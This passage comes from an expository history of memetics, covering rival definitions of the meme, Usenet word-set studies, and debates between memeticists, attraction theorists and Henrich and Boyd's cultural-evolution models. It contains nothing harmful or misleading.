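Lynch based his definition on where a memory came from. He called any item in memory a "mnemon" and reserved "meme" for a mnemon that exists because someone else already had it. Someone who hears about an earthquake on the evening news acquires a meme, but someone who lives through it has only a mnemon. Lynch saw that two people can hold the same belief without either having copied it from anyone. His definition is very hard to apply, though, because a researcher has to know how each person acquired each memory. The full wording, which Aunger quotes, also relies on the observer's own "abstraction system" to identify the item, so two observers who describe memories differently could count different memes in the same people.

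Aunger later proposed his own definition in *The Electric Meme* (2002), identifying memes with the readiness of groups of nerve cells to fire. This would make each meme an extremely brief state of the brain.

Other memeticists put memes outside the head. William Benzon (1996) proposed that memes are all of physical culture, including pots, knives, spoken words, songs and stone fortifications, because people exchange these things and researchers can count them. He treated the ideas and desires behind the objects as the equivalent of an organism's body. The biologist Derek Gatherer agreed that memes had to be observable. In *Why the thought contagion metaphor is retarding the progress of memetics* (1998), he objected to treating beliefs as things that pass from one host to another. Gatherer held that a meme exists only while someone performs the behavior or while the object lasts, and that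 the brain does not store memes.

Blackmore avoided the question of where memes are located by defining a meme as whatever people pass on when they imitate one another. People plainly imitate, so memes exist by definition, and she thought the real question was whether the concept is useful. Blackmore (2010), in *Memetics does provide a useful way of understanding cultural evolution*, illustrates the difference between existing and being useful with "plemes", her invented name for streets with plane trees. Plemes exist, and anyone can count them, but a science of plemes would probably discover nothing.

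Blackmore's definition excludes much social learning. In England, tits learned to peck through the foil tops of milk bottles, and the habit spread. Researchers think a pecked top drew other birds to the bottles, where each learned for itself that there was cream under the foil. Blackmore does not count this as a meme, because no bird copied another's actions. Kevin Laland and John Odling-Smee wanted to include every kind of social learning, Richard Brodie included all conditioning, and Liane Gabora counted every mental representation, however a person acquired it.

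Dennett's list of memes in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) included the wheel, wearing clothes, the *Odyssey*, calculus, chess and "Greensleeves". Chvaja could not place Dennett in either camp, because Dennett seemed to put memes both in brains and in books and tools. By 2017 Dennett was arguing that words are literally memes, along with ways of cooking, dancing and making axes.

An invented example shows why the choice of definition matters. Twelve people in a village know how to make a certain pot. One worked out the method alone, and the other eleven learned it from somebody else. The village has 300 of these pots. Over the next ten years, three of the eleven die, nobody new learns the method, and the remaining potters add 200 pots.

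| Whose definition | What counts as a copy | At the start | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawkins (1982) | A person who knows the method | 12 | 9 |
| Lynch | A person who learned it from someone else | 11 | 8 |
| Benzon | A pot | 300 | 500 |

The meme is dying out under Dawkins's and Lynch's definitions and thriving under Benzon's. Its estimated fitness would be below one under the first two and above one under the third, so two memeticists could study the same village and disagree about whether selection favored the pot.

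The definitions also clash over the distinction between an organism's genotype, its set of genes, and its phenotype, the body and behavior that the genes help to produce. By analogy, some memeticists spoke of "memotypes" and "phemotypes". Aunger points out that making a pot is part of the phenotype for those who put memes in the brain, but corresponds to the genotype for Gatherer's side.

Hull suggested a way to tell a meme from its expression. A gene's product does not contain enough information to reconstruct the gene, so the phenotype should be the form from which the other can't be reconstructed, as a diner may be unable to work out a recipe from a sauce. Aunger, in the *Conclusion* to *Darwinizing Culture*, accepts the principle but sees no way to apply it yet, a difficulty that Hull also noted. To measure how much information is lost between a meme and its expression, a researcher first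 has to know what information the meme contains.

### Four notes of Beethoven

Dawkins asked in 1976 how many memes there are in a symphony. Blackmore made the question famous with Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. Most people can hum its first four notes, and far fewer know the rest. *Three answers to three problems with memes*, an informal essay, quotes her asking in 1999 whether the symphony is a meme "or only the first four notes", and sums up her answer as "we don't need to know". She argued that geneticists don't have a clear answer for genes either.

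The usual compromise was to call the four notes a meme and the symphony a "memeplex", a group of memes that spread better together than apart. Dawkins had described religion this way in 1976, without using the word. In his account, the threat of hell makes people obey religious rules and faith discourages them from asking for evidence, so each idea helps the idea of God survive. Researchers could test this by comparing how well belief in God lasts in communities that do and do not teach hell. They would have to count the two beliefs separately, but the word "memeplex" made it easy to discuss the package without doing so. Chvaja notes that Blackmore preferred to talk about memeplexes, which let her avoid saying where one meme ends and the next begins.

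Critics found the compromise comical. *How big is a meme?* (2012), a blog post by a defender of memetics, quotes the skeptic Martin Gardner, who asked whether the Immaculate Conception is one meme or a memeplex made up of original sin and the Virgin Birth. The post also collects attempts to set a meme's size, including Brent Silby's definition of a meme as the smallest idea that copies itself completely while remaining intact. By this definition, the first four notes of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony qualify but the first three do not. This makes some sense, because the first three are one note repeated, and nobody who heard them in another tune could tell that they came from Beethoven.

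John Wilkins (1998) adapted Williams's definition of the gene to define a meme as the smallest unit of cultural information for which selection, favorable or unfavorable, is stronger than the unit's own tendency to change. In terms of the Price equation, the selection term has to outweigh the transmission term. This is a sensible condition for evolution by selection but an awkward definition of a meme, because if nothing counts as a meme unless selection acts on it, no study could find that memes spread by chance.

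Dennett, like Silby, looked for the smallest elements that replicate reliably. But Richard Pocklington, a Stanford anthropologist, and Best defined the unit in a 1997 paper as the largest piece of socially transmitted information that reliably survives transmission. They thought small pieces offer selection too little to work on, while large ones fall apart in copying and compete less often. For Beethoven's symphony, the largest unit depends on who copies it. Among people who hum in the street, it is the opening and perhaps a little more. Among orchestras, which play from printed scores, the whole symphony has stayed together for two centuries. Each unit could be useful in a study of the group it comes from, but a general theory of memes can't take its unit from this example.

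*How big is a meme?* concludes that nothing important depends on the line between memes and memeplexes, because the mathematics of changing frequencies is the same for both. The equations in the previous section do work for a trait of any size, but they describe only the trait the researcher picked. The four notes, for example, can spread through films and advertisements while performances of the symphony decline.

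### Rivals and ancestors

A test of selection also needs competitors, and Dawkins had admitted that memes have no alleles. *Modelling meme units* argues that memeticists need not list everything that belongs to a religion or a theory. It points out that nobody can specify the exact DNA behind blue eyes, and that it is enough to distinguish a gene's effects from those of its rivals. The argument works when the rivals are known, but for memes they usually weren't. Christianity, for example, may compete with Islam, with a football match on Sunday morning, or with both.

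The philosopher Kim Sterelny was skeptical of memes but thought the idea had its best chance with tools, because spears of different designs compete to be the one people make and use.

The best example is in Dawkins's 1989 notes. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but nearly everyone now sings "For the sake of auld lang syne", and the two versions compete for the same line. Dawkins argued that the "s" and "k" in "sake" are easy to hear in a crowd. If nineteen people sing the correct words and one sings the wrong ones, a child who doesn't know the song picks up the extra sounds, and the next child hears two people singing the mistake. Dawkins thought a similar hiss explained why people sing "Britannia rules the waves" instead of "Britannia, rule the waves", but he admitted that the wrong version is also easier to understand, so the two causes can't be separated in this case.

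Dawkins also proposed an experiment in which a few people would start singing "God saves our gracious Queen" to see whether it spread. The test has a defined variant, a known rival, a starting frequency close to zero and a predicted direction. It does not require a theory of what a meme is in the brain.

Blackmore and two colleagues tried something similar with the first four notes of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. The biologist David Sloan Wilson had objected that calling the notes a powerful meme explains nothing if the only sign of their power is that they are common. Blackmore agreed, and set out to measure their appeal separately. The experimenters let children aged four to eight press keys to play the openings of the Fifth and three other well-known symphonies as often as they liked. They predicted that the children would play the Beethoven most, whether or not they liked it best. The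 experiment failed because the experimenters could not find children who were old enough for the task but had never heard the music. The design was sound, since the experimenters had fixed the unit and the alternatives in advance, and new tunes written for the purpose would have avoided the problem.

Tracing descent was harder. Dennett, for all his enthusiasm, doubted that memetics could become a science, partly because clever people in similar circumstances invent similar things. He also thought ideas leave few tracks as they pass between minds, paper and computers. Blackmore found a possible case of independent invention in Dennett's own list of memes, which includes wearing clothes. If people in different places thought of that separately, counting the people who wear clothes would not tell us how many copied the idea.

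### Word sets on Usenet

In *Cultural Evolution and Units of Selection in Replicating Text* (1997), Pocklington and Best argued that units of selection "should be induced empirically not deduced a priori". They derived theirs from data on Usenet, a system of public discussion groups on the internet that was then receiving more than 80,000 messages a day. Usenet's software recorded which message each reply answered, providing a record of descent that hardly any other part of culture had.

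Pocklington and Best took 11,758 messages from one week in September 1995. After removing very common words such as "the" and cutting off word endings, they had 27,031 terms. They scored each term in each message, giving higher scores to terms that the message used often and few other messages used. They then used singular value decomposition, a standard statistical method, to find 209 sets of terms that tended to appear together, including "drink, milk" and "chlorine, depletion, ozone, stratosphere". They scored each message on how strongly it expressed each set.

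Pocklington and Best treated the word sets as signs of replicating ideas in people's minds, much as a chemist detects a protein by a part that sticks to a known substance. They then tested whether the use of any set correlated with success. They chose a discussion of 101 messages in a group for skeptics, about the conduct of a prolific and controversial member whom they called James Smith, and defined its success as the number of messages per unit of time. When messages came faster, they used the word set "james, smith, nazi" more, with a correlation of 0.70. Pocklington and Best concluded that the set was subject to selection.

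That conclusion goes too far. Words that occur together are weak evidence of copying, because two people who write about the ozone layer will both mention chlorine and the stratosphere even if neither has read the other. Usenet replies also often quoted the message they answered, which repeated its words whether or not the writer had adopted the idea.

The correlation also has problems. Pocklington and Best picked this word set because it fitted well, and they say many others also correlated with the discussion's activity. Picking the best of 209 sets does not account for the result, because they put the odds of such a correlation arising by chance at under one in a thousand, and 209 unrelated sets would produce one only about a fifth of the time. But those odds assume independent observations, and Pocklington and Best had smoothed the message counts over time. Two smoothed curves often rise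 and fall together by chance. An angry argument also produces both more messages and more insults, so the insults need not have attracted the replies.

The same records would have allowed a better test. Fitness is a property of individual messages, so the researcher could have counted the replies to each one and checked whether messages that called Smith a Nazi drew more replies than others posted at about the same time. Comparing the replies with the messages they answered would have shown how often the insult was passed on. These two measurements correspond to the two terms of the Price equation.

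### The comparison with the gene

Memeticists' standard reply to complaints about their unit was that Darwin worked out natural selection without knowing about genes, and that geneticists did good work for decades before anyone knew what a gene was made of. Blackmore and Hull both made this argument, and Hull advised memeticists to stop worrying about definitions and collect evidence. The anthropologist Gil-White, in *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, also argued that memes need not be exactly like genes for Darwinian methods to apply to culture.

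The reply is right that Darwin could do without a unit of heredity, because he could count and compare pigeons, finches and barnacles. Boyd and Richerson, who cited him as their model, did the same with customs and skills. But this supports studying cultural change without memes, not Blackmore and Dennett's claim that there is a second replicator with interests of its own. Darwin made no claim of that kind about heredity.

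The early geneticists did make one, and had evidence for it. Gregor Mendel crossed peas with round seeds and peas with wrinkled seeds, and all the offspring were round. When those plants fertilized themselves, the next generation had 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. Mendel explained this by supposing that each plant carries two factors for seed shape and passes on one of them at random, and that a seed is wrinkled only if it receives two wrinkled factors. A hybrid has one factor of each kind, so a quarter of its seeds should be wrinkled.

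If that is right, two thirds of the round seeds should carry the factor for wrinkling. Mendel grew 565 plants from round seeds, and 372 of them, or 66%, produced some wrinkled seeds. The factor had passed unchanged through a generation of round peas.

In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant measured how often pairs of fruit fly traits became separated in breeding, and used the rates to put six genes in order along a chromosome. Geneticists therefore had evidence that genes were discrete, stayed intact and had definite places before the structure of DNA was discovered in 1953. They defined a gene strictly by how it behaved, while leaving open what it was made of.

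Memeticists worked in the opposite order. According to Chvaja, Dawkins generalized from the gene, whose chemistry he knew, to the replicator, and from the replicator to the meme, and memeticists then looked for something physical that matched the meme. They had no ratio or rate that a physical structure could explain.

Aunger gives another reason why the comparison fails. When geneticists began, nothing else explained why offspring resemble their parents in such detail. When memeticists began, there were already several explanations for why people in a group think alike. Their genes may dispose them to it, they may have drawn the same lessons from the same surroundings, or they may have grown up among the same tools and buildings. Aunger concludes that memeticists would have to show how memes replicate before anyone would have to prefer their explanation. He notes that Boyd and Richerson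 had good arguments against genes or lessons from shared surroundings accounting for most of culture, since knowledge accumulates too fast for genes to explain and neighboring groups in the same environment have different customs. But those arguments support social learning, which does not require a replicator.

Studies of culture did produce some repeatable numbers, such as the correlations between students and their parents in religion and politics, though these are much less exact than Mendel's ratios. Researchers found the correlations by asking people what they believed and did, so they never had to decide how many memes there are in a religion.

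## Whether ideas are copied accurately enough to evolve, 1996 to 2008

Memeticists disagreed about what a meme is, but most assumed that people copy memes accurately enough for selection to act on them. Williams had given a rule for judging whether copying is accurate enough in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He counted hereditary information as a gene only if selection for or against it is several or many times stronger than its own rate of change. Wilkins later built a similar rule into his definition of a meme.

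Genes are copied accurately enough for selection to preserve even small advantages. A gene mutates about once in a million copyings, so a variant that gives its carriers only 0.01% more offspring has an advantage a hundred times its mutation rate. Ideas might not be copied accurately enough. If one listener in five gets an idea wrong, and nobody arrives at it independently, the people who hold it must pass it on to 25% more listeners than average just to keep its share constant.

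In *Théorie cognitive de la culture* (2002), the anthropologist Scott Atran restated the rule for things other than genes and gave computer viruses as an example that satisfies it. The viruses copy themselves almost exactly, with occasional changes, and the strains that get past antivirus programs leave more copies. Atran did not think most of culture works this way, and neither did the anthropologists Dan Sperber and Pascal Boyer.

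### Copying and rebuilding

Sperber wanted an "epidemiology" of ideas that would explain why some spread widely and last while others do not. In *Explaining Culture* (1996) he pointed out that, unlike a virus, which usually duplicates and occasionally mutates, an idea changes almost every time one person conveys it to another. Speakers give listeners evidence of what they mean, and listeners work out the rest from what they already know. In *An Epidemiology of Representations*, a talk for the website Edge, Sperber said that communication "is not a xerox machine", and that he disagreed with Dawkins on this point.

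Sperber (2000), in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, also argued that even near-perfect likeness does not prove copying. One thing is a copy of another only if the original helped to cause it, the two are alike in the relevant respects, and the likeness comes from the original. Laughter meets the first two conditions but not the third. One person's laugh sets off another's, and the two sound alike, but the second person already knew how to laugh.

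Sperber illustrated the last condition with two imaginary chains of people. In one chain, the first person looks briefly at a meaningless scribble and later draws it from memory. The next person does the same with that drawing, and so on. Each drawing differs a little from the one before and the differences add up, so someone given the drawings out of order could probably sort them. The other chain starts with a five-pointed star. Each copy is slightly crooked, but the next person recognizes it as a star and draws a star, so the tenth drawing is about as close to the first as the second was.

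The people who drew the star supplied much of the information themselves, while those who drew the scribble took nearly all of it from the drawing in front of them. The star still looks like the better replicator because its form survives.

Cultural attraction is the pull of shared human psychology that makes people rebuild ideas toward similar forms, called attractors, when they pass them on. In *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, Morin (2016) compares the process to a faulty photocopier that makes every copy darker than its original. If someone keeps copying the copies, the page eventually turns black. From then on every copy matches its original, so a visitor might think the machine worked.

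Selection needs differences that pass from one copy to the next, and attraction can erase them. If one person draws a star with a point that is too long and the next person corrects it, the long point isn't passed on, even if people would have liked it. Researchers can test for this by slightly changing an example and seeing whether learners reproduce the change. High similarity between copies isn't enough to tell copying from correction, because both produce it.

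### The Ten Commandments in the classroom

Atran argued in *The Trouble with Memes* (2001) that accurate transmission of cultural information is the exception. In an experiment first reported there, he tried to show that people fail to copy accurately even ideas that everyone thinks of as fixed. He asked university students to write down the meaning of three of the Ten Commandments: those on worshipping idols, keeping the Sabbath and honoring one's parents.

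The students expected to agree, but they didn't. In one class, students took the commandment against idols to mean serving only the Christian God, not caring too much about money, being true to oneself, or not following bad examples. One student took it to mean that he would not trust a liar. Atran then asked a second class what these answers meant, and nobody came up with a recognizable version of the commandment. Members of a Bible class at a Pentecostal church also interpreted other commandments in widely varying ways.

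The result is striking, but the experiment was informal. In his 2002 account, Atran does not say how many students took part or give any measure of how much their answers differed. Asking people what a sentence means invites them to go beyond it, and the students would have produced much closer copies if asked to repeat it. The second class also had only the first class's interpretations to work from, whereas people outside the experiment who hear a strange interpretation of a commandment can look up the text.

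Hartberg and Wilson, in *Sacred text as cultural genome*, treat this difference between text and interpretation as a system of inheritance. People copy sacred texts very accurately, and each generation cites and interprets them to guide its behavior. On this view, Atran measured how people use the text, not how accurately they copy it.

The distinction helps only if the text limits how people interpret it. Atran points out that the ancient Hebrews used the commandment against idols to justify war against their rivals in Canaan, and that Spanish conquerors used it to justify killing Mexicans who worshipped idols. Some of his students took it as advice about money. The commandment's wording survived and so has a long lineage, but the behavior it produced changed so much that selection for one of its effects, such as success in war, would explain little about why people repeat it now.

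### Instructions and products

Dawkins gave the memeticists' reply in his foreword to Blackmore's *The Meme Machine* (1999). He imagined a line of children copying a drawing of a Chinese junk, each from the previous child's copy, until the picture no longer looked like a junk. Then he imagined each child teaching the next to fold a paper junk. Some would forget a step and fail, but the tenth junk could be as good as the first.

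Dawkins had seen something like this happen. His father taught him to fold a paper junk, and the skill spread through his boarding school, where his father had learned it in a similar craze about 25 years earlier.

Dawkins argued that the children who fold paper pass on instructions, such as folding all four corners to the center of the square. If the teacher's fold is slightly off, the pupil sees what the teacher meant to do and folds to the exact center, so the error is not passed on. Blackmore generalized this into a distinction between copying the product and copying the instructions. A cook who tries to reproduce a soup by tasting it copies the product, and any mistake becomes part of the soup that the next cook tastes. A cook who follows the recipe copies the instructions, so one bad batch does not affect later ones.

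Sperber chose the star partly to answer Dawkins. He agreed that people correct such errors, but he thought this showed that they were doing something other than copying. The pupil cannot see an instruction in the teacher's hand movements, and has to infer that the teacher was aiming for the center. This is possible only because the pupil already understands intentions and knows that the center is a more likely target than a point three millimeters to the left.

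Both are partly right. Paper junks do form lineages. The order of the steps must come from the teacher, because a child who has never seen a junk folded is very unlikely to make one, but the precision of each step comes largely from the pupil. A new step could pass down the chain and compete with the old one, as Dawkins's argument requires, but pupils would correct a small change in an angle. Selection can therefore change the sequence of folds but hardly affect the angles.

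Critics also thought that memeticists had stretched the word "replication". Gil-White complained that Blackmore applied it to any imitation. Unlike Sperber, he did not think this counted against using Darwin's methods to study culture.

### Model 1: ideas that vary continuously

Whether Darwin's methods still work when copying is poor is partly a mathematical question. In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (2002), Henrich and Boyd accepted for the sake of argument the claims of Sperber, Atran and Boyer that ideas shade into one another, that people transmit them inaccurately, and that people rebuild them under the pull of attractors. They then asked whether these claims make selection unimportant.

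Henrich and Boyd also said the critics had misjudged the existing models. Of the 38 models in Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book, 19 already dealt with traits that vary continuously and allowed any amount of error in transmission. The complaint about discrete units applied to Dawkins, Dennett and Blackmore but not to much of the mathematical work.

In their first model, an idea is a number x between 0 and 1. A person at 0 thinks the Moon is a conscious being with moods and goals, and a person at 1 thinks it is a big rock. Values in between are mixed views, such as that the Moon's color shows its mood but physics controls its movement. People find such mixtures odd, so a learner who encounters one tends to infer a view closer to 0 or 1.

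Henrich and Boyd simulated 200 people whose views are values of x between 0 and 1, with a dividing line at 0.6. A learner who copies somebody below the line ends up halfway between that person's view and 0, and a learner who copies somebody above it ends up halfway between that person's view and 1. Learners also slightly prefer to copy people with higher values of x, perhaps because these people are more successful. Somebody at 1 is 5% more likely to be copied than somebody at 0.

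The attractors act quickly. A view of 0.3 becomes 0.15, then 0.075, and is below 0.01 after five rounds. Soon almost everyone is close to one extreme or the other, and the population behaves as if there were two discrete ideas. If views start out evenly spread, about 40% of people end up near 1. From then on the 5% advantage is the only systematic force left, and it raises this share to 90% in a little over 50 rounds and eventually to 100%. (In a small population, chance can lead to the other outcome.)

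The stronger the attractors, the better a model with discrete replicators describes what happens. Henrich and Boyd concluded that anyone who believes in several strong attractors cannot consistently reject models with discrete traits.

That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that learners always end up near the same attractor as the person they learn from. But people sometimes misunderstand each other completely, and one attractor may be stronger than the other. Suppose that in each round 10% of those who learn from a person near 1 end up near 0, and 2% of those who learn from a person near 0 end up near 1. With the same 5% advantage, the share near 1 settles at about 23% instead of 100%. With no advantage it would settle at about 17%, so selection still has an effect, but attraction largely determines the outcome.

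In *The role of attraction in cultural evolution* (2007), Nicolas Claidière and Sperber objected that Sperber had always meant attraction as a matter of probabilities, so that both attraction and selection affect where a population ends up. In *Defining and explaining culture* (2008), a comment on a book by Richerson and Boyd, they wrote that much of the dispute was only apparent and accepted that Sperber bore a good part of the blame for it. They considered the disagreement over the role of attraction genuine.

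### Model 2: learners who often get it wrong

The second model has two discrete ideas, A and B, and very poor transmission. Each time a learner tries to work out from someone's behavior which idea that person holds, the learner gets it wrong with probability u. If a share q of the population holds A and each learner copies one person, the share in the next round is

q′ = (1 − 2u)q + u

For genes, the error rate u is about one in a million, so the frequency q hardly changes without selection. Henrich and Boyd set u at 0.2. Since learners who guess at random are wrong half the time, this error rate is equivalent to copying the other person 60% of the time and guessing 40% of the time. A population in which 80% hold A would soon be split almost evenly. Sperber and Atran had this effect in mind when they said that inaccurate copying can't preserve a tradition.

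Henrich and Boyd then changed one assumption, so that each learner looks at ten people, judges each with the same 20% error rate, and adopts the idea that seems most common. This form of conformist copying reverses the trend.

| Round | Share holding A if learners copy one person | Share holding A if learners follow the apparent majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
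| 2 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Eventually | 0.50 | 0.97 |

(These figures assume that learners toss a coin when five people seem to hold each idea.)

If everyone holds A, a learner who observes ten people misjudges about two of them. The learner adopts B only if errors make at least half of the ten look like B-holders, which leads to the wrong choice about 2% of the time. Having ten teachers therefore greatly reduces the effect of errors that would ruin a tradition if each learner had only one. If only 20% of the population holds A at the start, the population moves toward B, and the share holding A falls to 3%.

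A better idea can also spread despite copying errors. In Henrich and Boyd's model, A spread when people who held it were twice as successful as people who held B and learners were more likely to look at successful people. If each learner looks at ten people and the error rate is 20%, an idea that doubles success can spread even when almost nobody holds it. But an idea that raises success by only half spreads only once about a fifth of the population has adopted it.

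Henrich and Boyd acknowledged this limit in general terms. Genes are copied accurately enough for tiny advantages to build up adaptations over millions of years. When copying is poor, only selective forces about as strong as the errors can build adaptations. They thought culture has such forces, because innovations spread within decades and people's preferences can favor an idea far more strongly than differences in survival do. This is Williams's rule applied to the accuracy of the whole population instead of each person.

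A more serious limit is that following the majority corrects only errors that go in both directions or are fairly rare. Suppose everyone holds A, but A is so odd that learners mistake 60% of its holders for holders of B. A learner who copies one person gets A right 40% of the time, while one who follows the majority of ten gets it right only about 27%. Conformity therefore protects a tradition against noise but can speed up its collapse toward a strong attractor.

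### Model 3: learners who usually do worse than their teacher

The third model has no discrete ideas and no exact copies. Each person has some level of skill, z, at a task such as making arrows or tracking prey, and everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. The most likely result falls short of that person's skill by α, and β measures how widely the results spread. A few learners do better than the person they copied, through luck or a useful mistake.

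Henrich and Boyd used the Price equation to find the change in average skill in a group of N learners:

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here ln N is the natural logarithm of N, and 0.577 is a constant that comes from the shape of the curve the model uses for the spread. The most skilled of N people is, on average, β ln N above the group's average. This is the selection term, because learners copy that person. The average learner then falls short of the teacher by α − 0.577β, which is the transmission term. Skill rises if the best member's lead over the group's average is larger than the average learner's shortfall.

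If α is 5 and β is 1, fewer than one learner in a hundred does better than the teacher. Even so, the average rises by about 0.18 per round in a group of 100. In a group of 50 it falls by about 0.51. The dividing line is about 83 people, from the condition

N > e^(α/β − 0.577)

The required group size depends on the ratio of α to β. If the typical error, α, doubles to 10 while the spread, β, triples to 3, a group of 16 is enough. Differences between learners help because the next round can copy whoever happened to do best. Sperber and Atran expected the opposite, because they thought people who end up with different ideas could not accumulate improvements.

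Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, where he argued that a sudden drop in the number of people who could learn from one another led to the loss of tools and skills over the last 8,000 years. The model shows how this could happen, but nobody has measured α or β for Tasmanian tools, so we can't say whether the population fell below the dividing line or people gave up the tools for another reason.

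The model also assumes, optimistically, that all learners recognize the most skilled person. Morin cites research showing that a hunter's performance is hard to judge accurately and that prestige can be a poor guide to competence. If learners chose their teachers at random, the selection term would be zero and average skill would fall by 4.42 each round, however large the group.

Henrich and Boyd used the same equation to show why researchers can study visible success without knowing the ideas behind it. If hunting returns depend partly on how long a hunter chases prey and partly on arrow length, learners who copy successful hunters will change the average of both. How fast each average changes depends on how much that trait affects returns and how much hunters differ in it. Researchers can therefore track returns first and study hunters' beliefs later.

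Henrich and Boyd concluded that culture can evolve adaptively without discrete units or accurate copying by individuals. They found that selection would not be ruled out even if culture were inaccurately copied, continuous and full of attractors, but they left it to observation to settle whether culture has these properties. Evidence that culture evolves is therefore not evidence for memes.

### The five misunderstandings

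Henrich, Boyd and Richerson returned to the subject in *Five misunderstandings about cultural evolution* (2008). They rejected these claims, which were common in debates about memetics:

- Ideas in the mind are rarely discrete, so models with discrete units are useless.
- Cumulative adaptive evolution requires replicators.
- Only the appeal of an idea's content has an important effect on its spread.
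- The fact that an idea has spread shows its cultural fitness.
- Selection matters only if new variants arise at random.

The models from 2002 answer the first two claims, and conformity and prestige answer the third.

The fourth claim repeats the mistake David Sloan Wilson had found in calling Beethoven's four notes a powerful meme. An idea can also become common because a powerful person imposed it.

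People often used the fifth claim to separate culture from biology, because inventors try to solve problems, whereas mutations do not occur because an organism needs them. Henrich and his coauthors replied that selection can still work. If ten potters each try to improve a glaze, six may succeed by different amounts, and other potters can still choose the best one. Deliberate invention and selection both change the average quality of the glazes, so a study has to estimate the effect of each.

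The psychologist Gabora (2011) took up the same five points and disagreed in *Five clarifications about cultural evolution*. She argued that ideas are neither discrete nor continuous. Each is spread over many nerve cells that respond to tiny features, so thinking of one idea can call up another that shares some of its features, which is how people come up with new ones. She also argued that the idea of a replicator leaves out something natural selection requires, which is that organisms use their genetic code in two ways. They copy it passively for their offspring and interpret it actively to build a body.

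Gabora's distinction explains why a giraffe that injures its neck doesn't have injured calves. Her objection is strong against memeticists, who wanted memes to match genes closely and never agreed on what corresponds to the body. It is weaker against Henrich and Boyd's third model, in which there is no code and learners copy acquired skills directly. That process satisfies Lewontin's conditions even if one reserves the term "natural selection" for something narrower.

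### What attraction theorists still dispute

Attraction theorists accept much of the mathematics. Morin agrees that many of Boyd, Richerson and Henrich's results hold even if people are poor imitators, and that accurate copying does occur. He gives three reasons why traditions can last without accurate copying. Most attempts at transmission can fail as long as enough succeed, people can hear the same thing many times from different sources, and some ideas are easy to restore after somebody distorts them. Henrich and Boyd's second model resembles the second reason.

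Researchers still dispute how people choose what to adopt. Morin doubts Boyd and Richerson's division between content bias and biases such as prestige, because he thinks people usually weigh content and prestige together. Someone who knows a little about both music and a friend may follow the friend's taste in pop music in general but ignore the friend's advice on hip-hop. Morin also thinks prestige decides what people adopt only where the content has little appeal of its own. His evidence is a study of Renaissance portraits, in which younger painters showed more sitters looking straight at the viewer than their elders did, despite the older painters' prestige. Babies also prefer faces that look straight at them.

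Alberto Acerbi and Alex Mesoudi had suggested that attraction is just guided variation under a new name. Morin replies that guided variation has two separate stages, learning alone and learning from others, and that attraction does not. The same habits of memory that preserve a legend that fits them will distort one that fits badly, so a single process accounts for both stability and change.

*What Misspellings Reveal About Cultural Evolution*, an essay in the magazine SAPIENS, reports that people tend to misspell the surname of the cognitive anthropologist Helena Miton as that of the poet John Milton. These mistakes are predictable because people make an unfamiliar name more like one they know.

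Claidière, Thom Scott-Phillips and Sperber proposed a way to record such changes in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (2014). For each type of item, a researcher estimates how many new items of every type it leads to. The record for two spellings of a name could look like this, with invented numbers:

| Spelling that people see | New uses of the familiar spelling | New uses of the unusual spelling | Total |
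|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Unusual | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Each use of the unusual spelling leads to more new uses of the name than each use of the familiar one, so it is fitter by a simple count of descendants. But more than half of those new uses revert to the familiar spelling. If each spelling starts with 100 uses, after three rounds the familiar one has about 222 and the unusual one about 12. If people copied every spelling exactly, each spelling would lead only to itself, and differences in how many new uses each led to would be selection in the ordinary sense. Claidière and his coauthors therefore treat selection as a special case of attraction.

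The Price equation gives the same result for the two spellings. Its selection term favors the unusual spelling, but its transmission term is larger and works against it. The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about which term usually matters more in culture. That is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between pottery and religion.

In *Culture without copying or selection* (2021), Acerbi, Mathieu Charbonneau, Miton and Scott-Phillips simulated populations in which people neither copied accurately nor preferred one item to another, but changed what they received in a consistent direction. Stable traditions still appeared. They also found that such change and accurate copying can work together, and that the two can leave different patterns in a population over time.

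## Why memetics produced few tests, and the end of its journal, 1998 to 2005

Henrich and Boyd's models show that ideas can evolve by selection even if people copy them badly, so poor copying did not stop memeticists from testing their theory. They could have measured what makes some ideas attractive and then checked whether those ideas spread. Very few did, and their journal closed in 2005.

### Memes that are good at spreading

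Memeticists explained why an idea was common by saying that it was good at spreading. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams, in *The Case for Memetics*, thinks there must be some truth in this, but worries that it is almost true by definition and too general to be of much scientific use.

Biologists have the same difficulty when they say that the fittest variants survive. They avoid it by measuring a quality that should affect fitness before they count the survivors. In Spiegelman's experiments with RNA, a researcher could measure how fast each molecule multiplied on its own and use the rates to predict which would take over a mixture.

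Memeticists usually started with something already common, such as a religion or a jingle, and looked for a quality that might have made it common. They were almost certain to find one, even by chance. If a researcher compares ten tunes on 20 qualities unrelated to popularity and to one another, the most popular tune will still rank first on at least one quality about 88% of the time.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that the only way to learn which memes would succeed was to wait and see. Another philosopher, Maria Kronfeldner, put the objection as a dilemma. Suppose a memeticist says that a tune spread because it was fit. If its fitness comes from what people enjoy or need, the idea of a meme adds nothing to the ordinary explanation of why tunes spread. If the memeticist can't say why it was fit, the explanation amounts to saying that a tune that spread was likely to spread.

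Tim Tyler quotes and rejects both objections in *Memetics Criticisms*, a web page that accompanies his 2011 book defending memetics. He replies that genetics doesn't explain why some genes are fitter than others either, and that biologists learn this from ecology. Likewise, psychologists and marketers know that some ideas are truer, shorter, funnier, more frightening or easier to remember than others. This answers Pigliucci, because anyone can measure an idea's length, or ask people how funny it is, before it spreads, but it doesn't answer Kronfeldner, because these qualities mostly matter through how people react to them.

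An example in Agner Fog's *Whatever happened to memetics?* (2023) supports Kronfeldner, although Fog sides with the memeticists. One researcher says a song became a hit because people like the melody, and another says it has a catchy tune. Fog prefers the second explanation because it draws attention to the song, but he accepts that the two are in effect the same.

Brodie came closest to a general account of fitness in *Virus of the Mind* (1996), where he claimed that successful memes appeal to anger, fear, hunger or lust. Most popular stories do, but most forgotten ones probably do too. Testing the claim required rating both popular and unpopular stories for these appeals.

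### Memes that harm their hosts

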